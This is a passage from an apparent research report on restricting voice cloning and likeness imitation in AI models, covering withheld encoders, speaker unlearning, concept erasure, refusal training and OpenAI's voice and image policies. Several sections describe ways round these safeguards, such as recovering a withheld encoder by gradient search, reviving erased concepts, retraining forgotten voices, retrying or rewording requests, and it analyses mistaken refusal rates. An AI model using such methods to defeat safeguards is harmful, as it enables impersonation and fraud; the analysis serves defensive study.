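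The evidence on Speechify is less encouraging, though it comes from an opponent. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the group prepared with law students and sent to US regulators in July, describes new tests of the product. Speechify now shows users a script to read aloud, but according to the complaint, the product accepts a recording of any other words. Users can also skip the reading by uploading a file, and either way they then tick a box. The testers say they cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure who had not licensed their voice, and used a clone of Biden's voice to repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls. These are allegations meant to persuade regulators to act. If they are accurate, Speechify's consent check lacks both of the comparisons it needs to work.

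## Can the ability to imitate be left out of a model or removed from it?

Consent checks, blocklists and output classifiers protect people only while the developer runs the system, because every request then has to pass through the developer's checks. If the developer releases the weights, users can run the model on their own computers and delete any check that came with it. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or add names to their blocklists. A developer who wants to publish a speech model without publishing a cloning tool has to build the restriction into the released files, either by leaving out a component that cloning needs or by changing the weights so that the model no longer copies certain people.

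### Publishing a model without its encoder

A cloning model takes in recordings only through its encoder, so a developer can encode a few approved recordings and publish the results with the model and its decoder while keeping the encoder private. Users can then choose any of the approved voices but can't add others. The model itself is unchanged and could still generate speech in a new voice if given the right input.

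The French research lab Kyutai used this design for Kyutai TTS 1.6B, which it released in July 2025. The model takes its voice from a 10-second sample, and the lab supplied hundreds of voices from existing speech datasets. In its announcement, Kyutai said that it was not releasing the cloning ability directly, "to prevent abuse", and invited people who wanted more voices to donate their own. The lab publishes both halves of its speech codec, Mimi, but withheld the component that turns a sample into a voice embedding.

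Kyutai preferred this to a watermark, a faint signal in generated sound that software can detect later. In the model card, Kyutai gives two reasons. Users of an open model can easily turn watermarking off, and in the lab's early experiments, encoding and decoding the audio with Mimi removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems use. A watermark also helps to identify a fake only after someone has made it, which is little use to a person who has just heard a relative's faked voice on the phone asking for money.

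Microsoft withheld a component only after it had found misuse of an earlier release. According to the log of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company published VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers, on 25 August 2025. It removed the code on 5 September because it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", which it did not describe. The project page still links to the weights of one version, and removing the code did not affect existing copies.

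In December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model in its *VibeVoice* family. According to the model card, the developers removed the acoustic tokenizer, the component that converts recordings, to prevent users from creating their own embeddings. They also made every file include an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI generated the speech. Two weeks later, Microsoft added 11 English voices and voices in nine other languages.

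Mistral left voice cloning out of the public version of its speech model. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the model card for the public weights, lists 20 preset voices and directs people who want others to AI Studio, the company's hosted service. vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, warns that supplying a reference recording produces an error because the public weights lack the encoder. On its own servers, Mistral could ask for proof of consent, keep records and close accounts, none of which it can do for a model on someone else's computer. Withholding the encoder also makes commercial sense, since anyone who needs a custom voice has to become a customer.

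A missing encoder limits one model, and users can switch to another. Kyutai had withheld voice cloning to prevent abuse, but six months later, in January 2026, it released its next speech model, Pocket TTS, which is small enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, users who run Pocket TTS locally can clone the voice from any audio sample.

### How close is a similarity of 0.419 to a convincing copy?

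A missing encoder is also a weaker barrier than it seems. In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (July 2026), Kim reported raising the average similarity between SupertonicTTS's output and 147 target speakers from 0.129 to 0.419 without the encoder that the model's developers had withheld. In November 2026, Chen showed the same weakness by identifying the encoder missing from Qwen3-Omni.

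Kim measured similarity with ECAPA, one of the embedding networks from the speaker-checking tests above. On this scale, pairs of recordings of different people average 0.100, and only one pair in 20 scores above 0.302. Pairs of recordings of the same person have a median score of 0.680. An average of 0.419 is therefore a little more than halfway from the different-person average to the same-person median.

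How often a voice login would accept these imitations depends on its threshold. At a threshold of 0.410, the verification system wrongly accepts 1.0% of strangers and wrongly rejects 1.0% of genuine recordings. It would accept the imitations of 52% of the 147 people. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.527, so that only one stranger in 1,000 gets through, the system still accepts 95% of genuine recordings but only 11.6% of the imitations.

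Kim did no listening test, so nobody knows whether the imitations would fool a friend or relative. There is also no measurement of how well SupertonicTTS clones voices with its own encoder. The model is small, and some of the remaining gap may come from its limits rather than from the missing encoder. Kim concludes that withholding the encoder "removed a convenience but not the capability". This seems right for a rough likeness, but Kim's measurements don't establish that the copies are convincing. Kim also notes that few systems withhold an encoder, and an impersonator would usually find it easier to use a model that includes one.

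### Setting the voice only at the decoder

Most codecs mix the words and the voice in the same codes. A codec could instead keep the voice out of the codes and have the decoder add it from a separate speaker embedding. A voice assistant built this way would have much less opportunity to start speaking in its user's voice, because the decoder would apply the actor's voice to whatever codes it received.

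In *21Codec*, Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) built such a codec to keep a voice stable in live speech. Ordinary decoders that work on short pieces of sound have to infer the speaker again for each piece and can drift from one voice to another. To remove the voice from the codes, they trained the encoder against a second network that tried to identify the speaker from them. The encoder's penalty was smallest when that network rated all speakers equally likely. They also shifted the resonances of the training recordings at random, which changes a voice's timbre but preserves its pitch and intonation. This made the decoder rely on the embedding for the timbre.

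The researchers then encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another person's embedding. The resulting speech had an average similarity of 0.763 to the new speaker, compared with 0.869 when the embedding came from a different recording of the original speaker. Its similarity to the original speaker was 0.283, not far above the 0.191 between the two people's real recordings.

Twenty listeners also rated pairs of recordings from 1 (different speakers) to 5 (same speaker). When the original and new speakers spoke the same language, converted speech paired with a recording of the new speaker scored 3.58, while two genuine recordings of one person scored 3.89. Converted speech paired with a recording of the original speaker scored 2.05, compared with 1.50 for two different people, so listeners could still hear a trace of the original voice.

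The codes still contain a good deal of information about the speaker. A network trained to pick the speaker out of 41,481 people from the codes alone was right 5.14% of the time, compared with 7.36% for a similar codec without the special training. That is a 30% reduction, but still about 2,000 times better than chance. The speech was also less intelligible. Speech recognition software got 9.5% of the words wrong after 21Codec had encoded and decoded a recording, and 14.0% when the speaker changed, compared with 4.7% for the similar codec.

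Lindevelt and colleagues did not test a conversational model, so it is only an inference that the design would prevent unprompted imitation. The design would also suit hosted access much better than open weights. A company can fix the embedding to an actor's voice on its own servers, but 21Codec's decoder takes embeddings from a public network, so anyone with the weights could supply any voice. A published decoder would need a fixed table of presets instead of that open input. The researchers mention a learned table of speakers as a possible variation but have not measured one.

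### Training a model to forget a speaker

A company may want its model to clone most people's voices but not those of people who object. When Kim and colleagues trained the speech model VoiceBox from scratch without the recordings of ten of its speakers, the average similarity between those speakers and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

Their alternative, teacher-guided unlearning, takes advantage of a feature of VoiceBox. If the model receives a text but no recording, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so every attempt sounds like someone else. Training then works as follows:

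1. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives only a text and speaks it in a random voice.
2. The model that is to forget, the student, receives the same text along with a recording of the person who objected.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to make its speech match the teacher's.

If θ is the teacher, θ⁻ the student, y the text and x_f the recording, the aim is

θ⁻(x_f, y) ≈ θ(y)

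In about 80% of the training examples, the student model instead receives a recording of someone else and is trained to clone that voice as usual, so that it can still clone other voices.

The researchers wanted random voices because a consistent disguise would be easy to undo. If the student simply raised the pitch of every forgotten voice, a user could lower it again. They proposed a metric for this randomness, spk-ZRF, short for "speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting". For each test text, they compute one speaker embedding from the student's reply to a forgotten speaker's recording and another from the teacher's speech without any recording. They convert the two embeddings into probability distributions P and Q and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

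JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The metric is 1 minus the average divergence over all n test texts:

spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the student's voices are about as random as the teacher's. The unlearned model scored 0.871, but the original model, which copied the speakers faithfully, scored 0.846, so the metric separates success from failure by only 0.025. The formula also compares each reply only with one random voice, not with the other replies. A model that always answered in the same average-sounding voice could therefore score well without being random.

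The similarity scores are stronger evidence. Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169. For pairs of real recordings, the researchers measured an average similarity of 0.66 when both were of the same person and 0.09 when they were of different people, with the middle half of the different-person scores between 0.02 and 0.17. So the replies were about as close to the forgotten speakers as a somewhat similar stranger would be. Listeners' average similarity rating also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5. The model still cloned other people almost as well as before (0.631, down from 0.649).

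Unlearning also worked for a speaker who was not in the original training data. It did little damage to the cloning of other people who sounded like a forgotten speaker. The similarity between their voices and their clones fell from 0.637 to 0.622. But a model that treats a forgotten person differently from someone who sounds like them must still be able to recognise the forgotten voice. This suggests that the training redirected the ability to copy that voice without erasing all the information the model held about it.

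Kim and colleagues tested whether further training could restore the forgotten voices. With one minute of audio from each forgotten speaker, similarity stayed at 0.162. With 15 minutes each, it rose to 0.735, slightly higher than before unlearning, but similarity for other speakers fell to 0.303. The model had lost much of its ability to clone anyone else and had become more like an ordinary speech model for the ten forgotten speakers.

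The researchers argue that a fraudster with a short clip would fail, and that one with 15 minutes of audio could train some other speech model anyway. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of audio, because the one-minute attempt also ran for fewer than half as many training steps. Their argument about other models also applies to the fraudster with the short clip, who could use an open model that clones a voice from a few seconds of speech and hasn't been trained to forget any voices.

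### Forgetting 100 speakers

Many more than ten people might object to being imitated. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the open model StyleTTS2 forget 1, 15 and 100 speakers from its training data. They adapted teacher-guided unlearning and added a variant, encoder-guided unlearning, in which the student model learns to match the embedding of another real speaker instead of the teacher's output. Another version penalised the model whenever its output stayed close to a forgotten speaker.

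They compared these methods with two filters that replace a forbidden speaker's recording with someone else's before it reaches the model. The automatic filter identifies forbidden speakers by their similarity score, while the perfect filter is given every speaker's identity.

The table shows how well each method separated permitted speakers from forgotten ones. The score (AUC) is the probability that a random clone of a permitted speaker is closer to that speaker's reference recording than a random output for a forgotten speaker is to the forgotten speaker's recording. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation.

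| Method | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Automatic filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The penalty worked very well for a single speaker but damaged the speech. Recognition software misidentified 7.9% of the words in replies to that speaker's recordings, up from 2.7%. With 100 speakers, every unlearning method largely failed. Encoder-guided unlearning left an average similarity of 0.81 for forgotten speakers and 0.83 for permitted ones. The researchers suggest that with so many voices close together, moving the output away from one forgotten speaker pushes it towards another.

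The automatic filter failed in the opposite way. At the embedding network's default threshold, it mistook so many permitted people for forbidden ones that the model mostly stopped reproducing their voices too, and their average similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The success of the perfect filter shows that filtering depends heavily on recognising the speaker correctly.

The researchers also measured the worst case by comparing each reply to a forgotten speaker with whichever of the other forgotten speakers it most resembled. The similarity averaged 0.91 for all methods with 15 speakers and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100, well above this network's same-voice threshold of 0.86. Lertpetchpun and colleagues call this unresolved identity leakage.

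The study's results allow another explanation. With the perfect filter, the model never received a forbidden recording and cloned only permitted people, yet the scores were the same, 0.91 with 15 speakers and 0.94 with 100. If the list is long enough, almost any voice will resemble someone on it, at least according to this network. The high scores may therefore reflect the measurement more than what the model retains, and the study had no listeners to settle the question. The failure to separate 100 forgotten speakers from everyone else is better evidence that unlearning does not yet scale.

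Teacher-guided unlearning also did much worse here than in the original experiments. For one speaker, similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.77, while replacing the speaker with someone else gives about 0.63. This may be partly because the researchers retrained only one module of StyleTTS2. Good results on VoiceBox don't guarantee good results on another model.

### Suppressing a voice while the model runs

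Retraining is also slow. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied teacher-guided unlearning to F5-TTS, another open model. The process took 430 hours on two graphics processors. Similarity to the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and the model also got worse at cloning other people, with similarity falling from 0.678 to 0.549.

Their own method, TruS, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it generates speech. The system first averages the activations for recordings of 30 people who have not opted out. When someone who has opted out appears as the reference speaker, it calculates the direction S in which their activations X differ from that average, and reduces X along this direction:

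X′ = X − α (X · S) S

S has length 1, so X · S measures how far X extends in the direction of S. Setting α to 1 would remove exactly that component of X, but the researchers used 1.2. The system skips layers and steps where the person's activations are already close to the average.

TruS needs only one recording of the person and works for people the model never trained on. It reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for others. The emotion in the voice barely changed, but for speakers outside the training data the share of wrong words rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. If the similarity scale is close to the one Kim and colleagues used, where strangers score about 0.09, TruS moved the voices about a third of the way from a faithful clone to a stranger.

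The system also has to recognise which speakers have opted out. The researchers applied TruS only to those speakers and counted the model's output for everyone else as unchanged, so they assumed perfect recognition. Lertpetchpun and colleagues' automatic filter showed that this step can fail badly. TruS is also code that runs alongside the model, so anyone with the open weights can leave it out. That makes it a tool for hosted services, but a service that can recognise someone on its opt-out list could simply reject the recording. The main advantage of TruS over rejection is that the user still gets usable speech.

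### Erasing faces and styles from image models

Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. They often associate a celebrity's or artist's name with a particular look, and developers can try to break that link. Researchers call this concept erasure. Early methods, from 2023 and 2024, retrained the model to steer away from the concept, mapped it to a broader one, or calculated a change to the weights directly, according to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

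Such changes can now be very fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with little damage to images of the celebrities the model was meant to keep. By contrast, every unlearning method that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried failed at forgetting 100 speakers. But the celebrity test used ordinary prompts, and the faces may still be recoverable by other means.

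In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model that avoids a concept from one that has lost the knowledge needed to draw it. They applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, all seven looked successful, and a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the images.

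The researchers then searched for inputs that would bring the concept back. It returned in 71% of the images with UCE, an early method that calculates the new weights directly, but in only 6% with STEREO, a newer method that includes such searches in its training. The more resistant methods did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in 53% of the images after erasure with STEREO, compared with 75% after UCE. Even a model treated with STEREO completed the erased concept in 21% of cases when the original model had done the first 10 of the 50 steps.

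Results from October 2026 are better. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for erasing Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift's face from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model. After erasure with STEREO, ordinary prompts produced neither, but a recovery test that used no text brought back the style in 46% of cases and the face in 94%. The researchers' own method trains the model on pairs of images, one with the style or face and an edited copy without it. With this method, the style never returned in seven recovery tests, and face-recognition software detected Swift in at most 8% of cases. The researchers checked the supposed matches from three of the tests and judged them all false alarms. However, they were testing their own method, and STEREO had also looked secure until a new kind of test appeared.

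Further training can also undo an erasure, even when the new images have nothing to do with the erased concept. In the worst case reported in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an erased object came back after training on 50 images. Van Gogh's style took longer to return, and it did not return at all when the erasure method had changed only the layers that link the text to the image.

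Retraining requires the weights, and so do most searches for inputs that revive an erased concept. Four of five earlier attacks that Li and colleagues compare need access to the model's internals. Users of a hosted image service lack that access, so the same erasure should be harder to defeat there than in a model anyone can download.

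## How are models trained to decline imitation, and how reliably do they do so?

Unlike unlearning and concept erasure, refusal training does not remove a model's ability to imitate. That suits a product like ChatGPT, whose preset voices depend on the same ability.

### From a written policy to a refusal

Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with ideal answers until it tends to give similar ones. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

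For its reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI generated the first-stage examples from written policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

1. Developers attach the policy for the relevant category, such as privacy, to a request and add an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model thinks through the policy, decides whether to comply or refuse, and writes an answer.
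3. Another model, which can also read the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
4. The model in training receives the original request without the policy and learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from step 2.

The last step leaves the policy out of the input, so the model has to learn the policy's content. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model based on whether it refused correctly.

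OpenAI gives less detail about GPT-4o. It turned the problems that red teamers found into tests, and in some cases generated artificial training examples aimed at those problems.

A model trained this way learns when to refuse more than it learns what a harmful answer looks like, so its response depends mainly on how it interprets the request. Yuan and colleagues show this with two requests to o3 that asked for the same technical figures about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge.

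Models could mishandle requests for imitation in the same way. A model that had learned to react to names would refuse to read a text in a famous actor's voice. It would help if the user instead asked for a deep, gravelly voice with the actor's accent and long pauses, without naming the actor, though the result might sound nearly as much like the actor. It might also refuse a harmless request to explain what makes the actor's voice distinctive.

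### From refusals to safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a choice between complying and refusing works poorly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In biology, for instance, a strict policy turns away students, while a lenient one gives dangerous details to anyone with a plausible story. They propose safe completion, which assesses the answer instead of the request. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general information where details would be dangerous, and to decline the rest with a short reason and an alternative.

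The main change is in reinforcement learning. Each answer receives a safety score s, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a clear explanation and a useful alternative. The table uses invented scores to apply the formula to a request to read a birthday message in a named singer's voice.

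| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing imitation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A vague but noticeable resemblance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A brief explanation, then a playful reading in the preset voice | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A grader that checked only whether the model declined the imitation could score the last two answers equally. The product is higher for the last one, and it penalises a partial imitation, but less than a full one.

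Yuan and colleagues tested the method on roughly 9,000 prompts sampled from real ChatGPT use. These concerned illicit acts, sexual content, hate and private information, but not imitation. A grader for a voice model would have to evaluate the audio of the answers, not just transcripts.

On the subjects the researchers did test, safe completion did better than refusal training. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, gave safe answers more often than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe with safe completion and 87% with refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more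 helpful in 30%.

The automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the reviewers' verdict. The scoring guide listed a flat refusal as an example of an answer worth 1 on a scale of 1 to 4, so a model trained to refuse flatly was bound to score badly on malicious requests. The reviewers had no such guide to OpenAI's preferences. In the controlled comparison, however, the model trained on safe completion gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit acts, though the researchers say the additional ones were probably less harmful.

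OpenAI adopted the method with GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company changed its written rules to match on 12 September. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still tells models simply to decline when a user states an illicit purpose. If a user says they want a relative's voice to trick someone into sending money, the model should therefore refuse and not offer a similar voice.

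Other researchers want to improve refusals without replacing them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) agrees that refusal-based safety can be shallow and brittle, but its method doesn't change which requests a model accepts or declines. It changes the model's activations so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### How often did GPT-4o refuse correctly?

The clearest figures on refusals that involve a person's identity come from GPT-4o, but they cover recognising voices, not producing them. OpenAI tested whether the model refused to identify speakers by voice alone but still identified them when the words revealed who they were, as with a famous quotation. A related test covered questions about a speaker's traits, where the model should refuse to judge how intelligent someone sounds but may say, with some hedging, that they seem to have a British accent.

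| Share of correct responses | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to identify a speaker that it should refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Requests to identify a speaker that it should answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Training cut the share of prohibited requests that the model failed to refuse from 17% to 2%. The model also answered more of the permitted requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything, but 17% of permitted requests still failed.

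The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on what users ask. If 100 of 1,000 identification requests were forbidden, the released model, at its tested rates, would refuse 98 of them and 153 of the 900 permitted ones, so 61% of its refusals would be mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because the permitted requests in OpenAI's test, such as famous quotations, appear to have been close to the boundary, and many everyday requests would be easier. The system card doesn't give the number of requests in the test.

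A 98% success rate is also weaker protection than it sounds if people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who asked 35 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. The model may refuse some requests every time and answer others on the first attempt, which would make repeating a request less useful and wording it carefully more useful.

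These speaker identification numbers don't measure how well a model declines to imitate a voice. A grader can check a transcript to see whether the model named a speaker it shouldn't have. A test of imitation would have to score both the words and the sound, because a model could agree to imitate someone and do it badly, or decline in words while its voice drifts towards the person's. The numbers also come from an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

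### Do refusals learned in text carry over to speech?

Developers have far more experience with refusals in text than in audio. To find out whether text refusals carried over to speech, OpenAI gave GPT-4o spoken versions of its text safety tests. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of cases in text and 93% in audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of cases in text and 82% in audio.

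The difference in unsafe answers is small, but it means 7 failures per 100 requests instead of 5. A single network handles both text and sound, so it makes sense that a rule learned in one form largely applies in the other. OpenAI also tested the model with its own preset voices and 27 English voices of people from many countries, and found no difference in safety behaviour across speakers. All of this speech was synthetic and presumably clear, whereas noise and interruptions seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards.

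The transfer from text to audio helps with rules about what a model may say. It probably helps less with imitation, because a model can't learn from text how an acceptable accent sounds different from a particular person's voice. Text examples can teach it to recognise a request for imitation, but it has to learn that difference from audio.

### Accents, parodies and quotations

A model that declines imitation needs a rule for telling imitation apart from harmless requests that resemble it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the Spec contains a short rule on voices. A model that can generate speech should use only the preset voice selected by the user or developer. It may vary its tone, pace and vocabulary, as long as a human speaker could make the same changes. The rule has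 the second-highest of five levels of authority, above developers and users, so asking for an exception should not work.

Accents have a separate rule, which tells models to be willing to speak in all of them. The Spec illustrates both acceptable answers and errors:

| Situation | Acceptable answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a greeting in an Italian accent | A realistic accent | An exaggerated accent and altered words |
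| The user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent | The explanation in a realistic accent | A refusal, or added stereotypes |
| The user asks about Mount Everest and mentions no accent | The same voice as before | A Nepalese accent |
| The model is speaking as an old lady, and the user asks for more intelligent wording | The old lady's voice with more formal words | A switch to a male voice |

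Millions of people may share an accent, so using one does not identify anybody, and the Spec classes the refusal in the second row as an error. The old lady example shows how much a preset voice may change, since an actor can play an old woman and still be recognisable.

Impressions are harder to classify. A skilled impressionist can come close to a politician's voice, so a limit based on what a human speaker could do does not clearly exclude them. An output classifier might also miss them. If the model exaggerated the politician's rhythm and intonation but kept the preset's timbre, the speaker embedding could stay above the threshold even though listeners would recognize the politician immediately.

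A model can read out a politician's speech, or a parody of it, in its preset voice, because the voice rule restricts only the sound. Other rules may still restrict the words. For example, OpenAI tells models not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, but to offer an alternative such as a discussion of the song's themes.

Companies also have rules for their users, which they can enforce by closing accounts. The policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as forbidding people to impersonate others "in misleading ways", which leaves room for obvious parody. It quotes Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, as telling users to be creative but not to impersonate public figures or private individuals. A model can't fully enforce a ban on misleading uses, because a clip that was plainly a joke in the conversation can mislead people once someone posts it without context. OpenAI's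 Spec makes the same point about scams and spam. Harm of this kind depends on what people do with the output afterwards, so the company deals with it mainly at the system level.

Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. It tries to explain the rules it does set, and wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out such rules itself. By contrast, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version of the Spec as covering every reason for its models to refuse.

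One of Anthropic's firm rules, quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI character. The rule leaves Claude free to play a role and does not determine how closely that role may resemble a real person. Under Anthropic's general approach, Claude would have to consider who the person is, what the user wants the text for and whether anyone is likely to be fooled.

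Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement fail in different ways. A rule such as "use only the preset voice" is easy to test and leaves users little room to argue for exceptions, but it also excludes harmless uses, such as reading a story in the user's own voice. A model that relies on judgement can allow such uses, but it may answer two similar requests differently. OpenAI set an even broader rule for music in the first limited release of GPT-4o's voice mode, instructing the model not to sing at all. This meant the model did not have to determine which songs were under copyright, but the rule also excluded harmless requests such as "Happy Birthday".

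OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision of 29 October 2026 organises the Spec around five values, includes more on using judgement in unfamiliar situations and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. The accent examples were in the 2025 version's style guidance, so they may no longer apply. The preset-voice rule was among the limits on what models may do.

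A written rule is also only a target. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems, and they introduce tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

### What can a refusal do that a filter can't?

A voice classifier compares only sounds, while a model can also use the rest of the conversation. It can respond differently to the same request depending on whether the user is preparing a fraud-awareness course or has just asked how to get past a bank's security questions. It can also refuse to read a script for a fraudulent call in a permitted voice, which a classifier that checks only the speaker would allow.

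A refusal also comes before the model produces any forbidden sound, whereas a streaming classifier may need a second or two of speech before it reacts. A refusal can include an explanation, and a user who is refused by mistake can clarify the request, while a user whom GPT-4o's classifier cuts off by mistake loses the conversation. Dishonest users can invent a clarification, though, and the model usually cannot distinguish it from an honest one.

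Consent is a particular problem because a user may say that a recording is of their own voice, or that the speaker has agreed to the cloning, and nothing in the conversation proves it. OpenAI's Model Spec handles a similar problem, in translating or editing material that users supply, by having the model assume that the user has the necessary rights. OpenAI may block requests or watch for abuse at the system level, partly because the model often lacks the context to decide. Under the Spec, models should also not ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A cloning service that followed the same approach would accept almost any claim of consent, unless it also compared the recording with a live statement by the speaker.

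Refusals can't stop unprompted imitation, because there is no request to refuse. OpenAI's list of safeguards for GPT-4o reflects this. It includes refusal training for speaker identification, which a user has to request, but not for unauthorised voice generation.

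## Why are faces and artistic styles harder to restrict than voices?

A voice assistant speaks in one voice at a time, so OpenAI could limit ChatGPT to nine voices without losing much. An image generator limited to nine faces would be useless for most of what people want, such as crowds, historical scenes, cartoons of politicians, and pictures of their own families or of people who don't exist. The developer therefore can't rely on a short allowlist and has to decide which faces to block.

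Checking the output is harder as well. GPT-4o's classifier only has to check whether speech matches the preset voice in use, and OpenAI has recordings of every preset. An image classifier would have to check whether any face in a picture belongs to a real person who hasn't agreed to appear. No company has a reference photograph of everyone, and an invented face may resemble somebody by chance. A picture can also contain a dozen faces, some half turned away or drawn as caricatures.

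Image models learn famous faces from their training data. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generator built into ChatGPT in March 2025 could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. To depict a private individual, the user usually has to upload a photograph.

A developer can prevent that by rejecting every photograph of a person. The software then only has to detect people, which is much easier than recognising them. OpenAI tested a classifier of this kind on almost 4,000 images. It caught 99% of the images that showed a photorealistic person, and 90.5% of the images it flagged were correct. It was worse at telling adults from children. OpenAI had banned edits to photographs of children and tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. It labelled only 77.6% of the adults correctly, so some adults were probably unable to edit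 pictures of themselves.

### OpenAI's changing rules on real people

OpenAI's earlier image models, the DALL-E series, had safeguards intended to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 the company began allowing ChatGPT to draw adult public figures. It blocked only certain kinds of picture, such as erotic or hateful ones, and photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted at all.

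OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, gave another reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). A ban on depicting public figures would require OpenAI to decide who counts as one, and Jang did not want the company to judge who was "important enough". Jang also argued that companies undervalue small everyday benefits, such as better memes, because broad restrictions always feel safest.

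An opt-out list shifts the work from the company to the person depicted, who has to know that the model can draw them and that the list exists. Many will find out only after someone has made a picture they dislike. A reader of Jang's post asked how opting out would work for people who aren't public figures. To protect someone who appears only in uploaded photographs, OpenAI would have to compare every upload with the faces on the list.

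The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that Jang's reasons don't fully explain the decision. It notes that xAI's competing Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and that American attitudes to content moderation were shifting. These pressures would help explain the timing, but they don't refute Jang's argument about who counts as a public figure.

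Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite default for Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, and for the social app built on it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) cites the realism of the output as a reason for caution about deception and the misuse of people's likenesses. At launch OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs that showed people and didn't accept video uploads at all. It also blocked generated videos of real people, famous or not, unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. Developers who used the model in their own programs through OpenAI's API had no cameo feature. The API rules quoted in *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, excluded real people altogether and rejected any input image with a human face.

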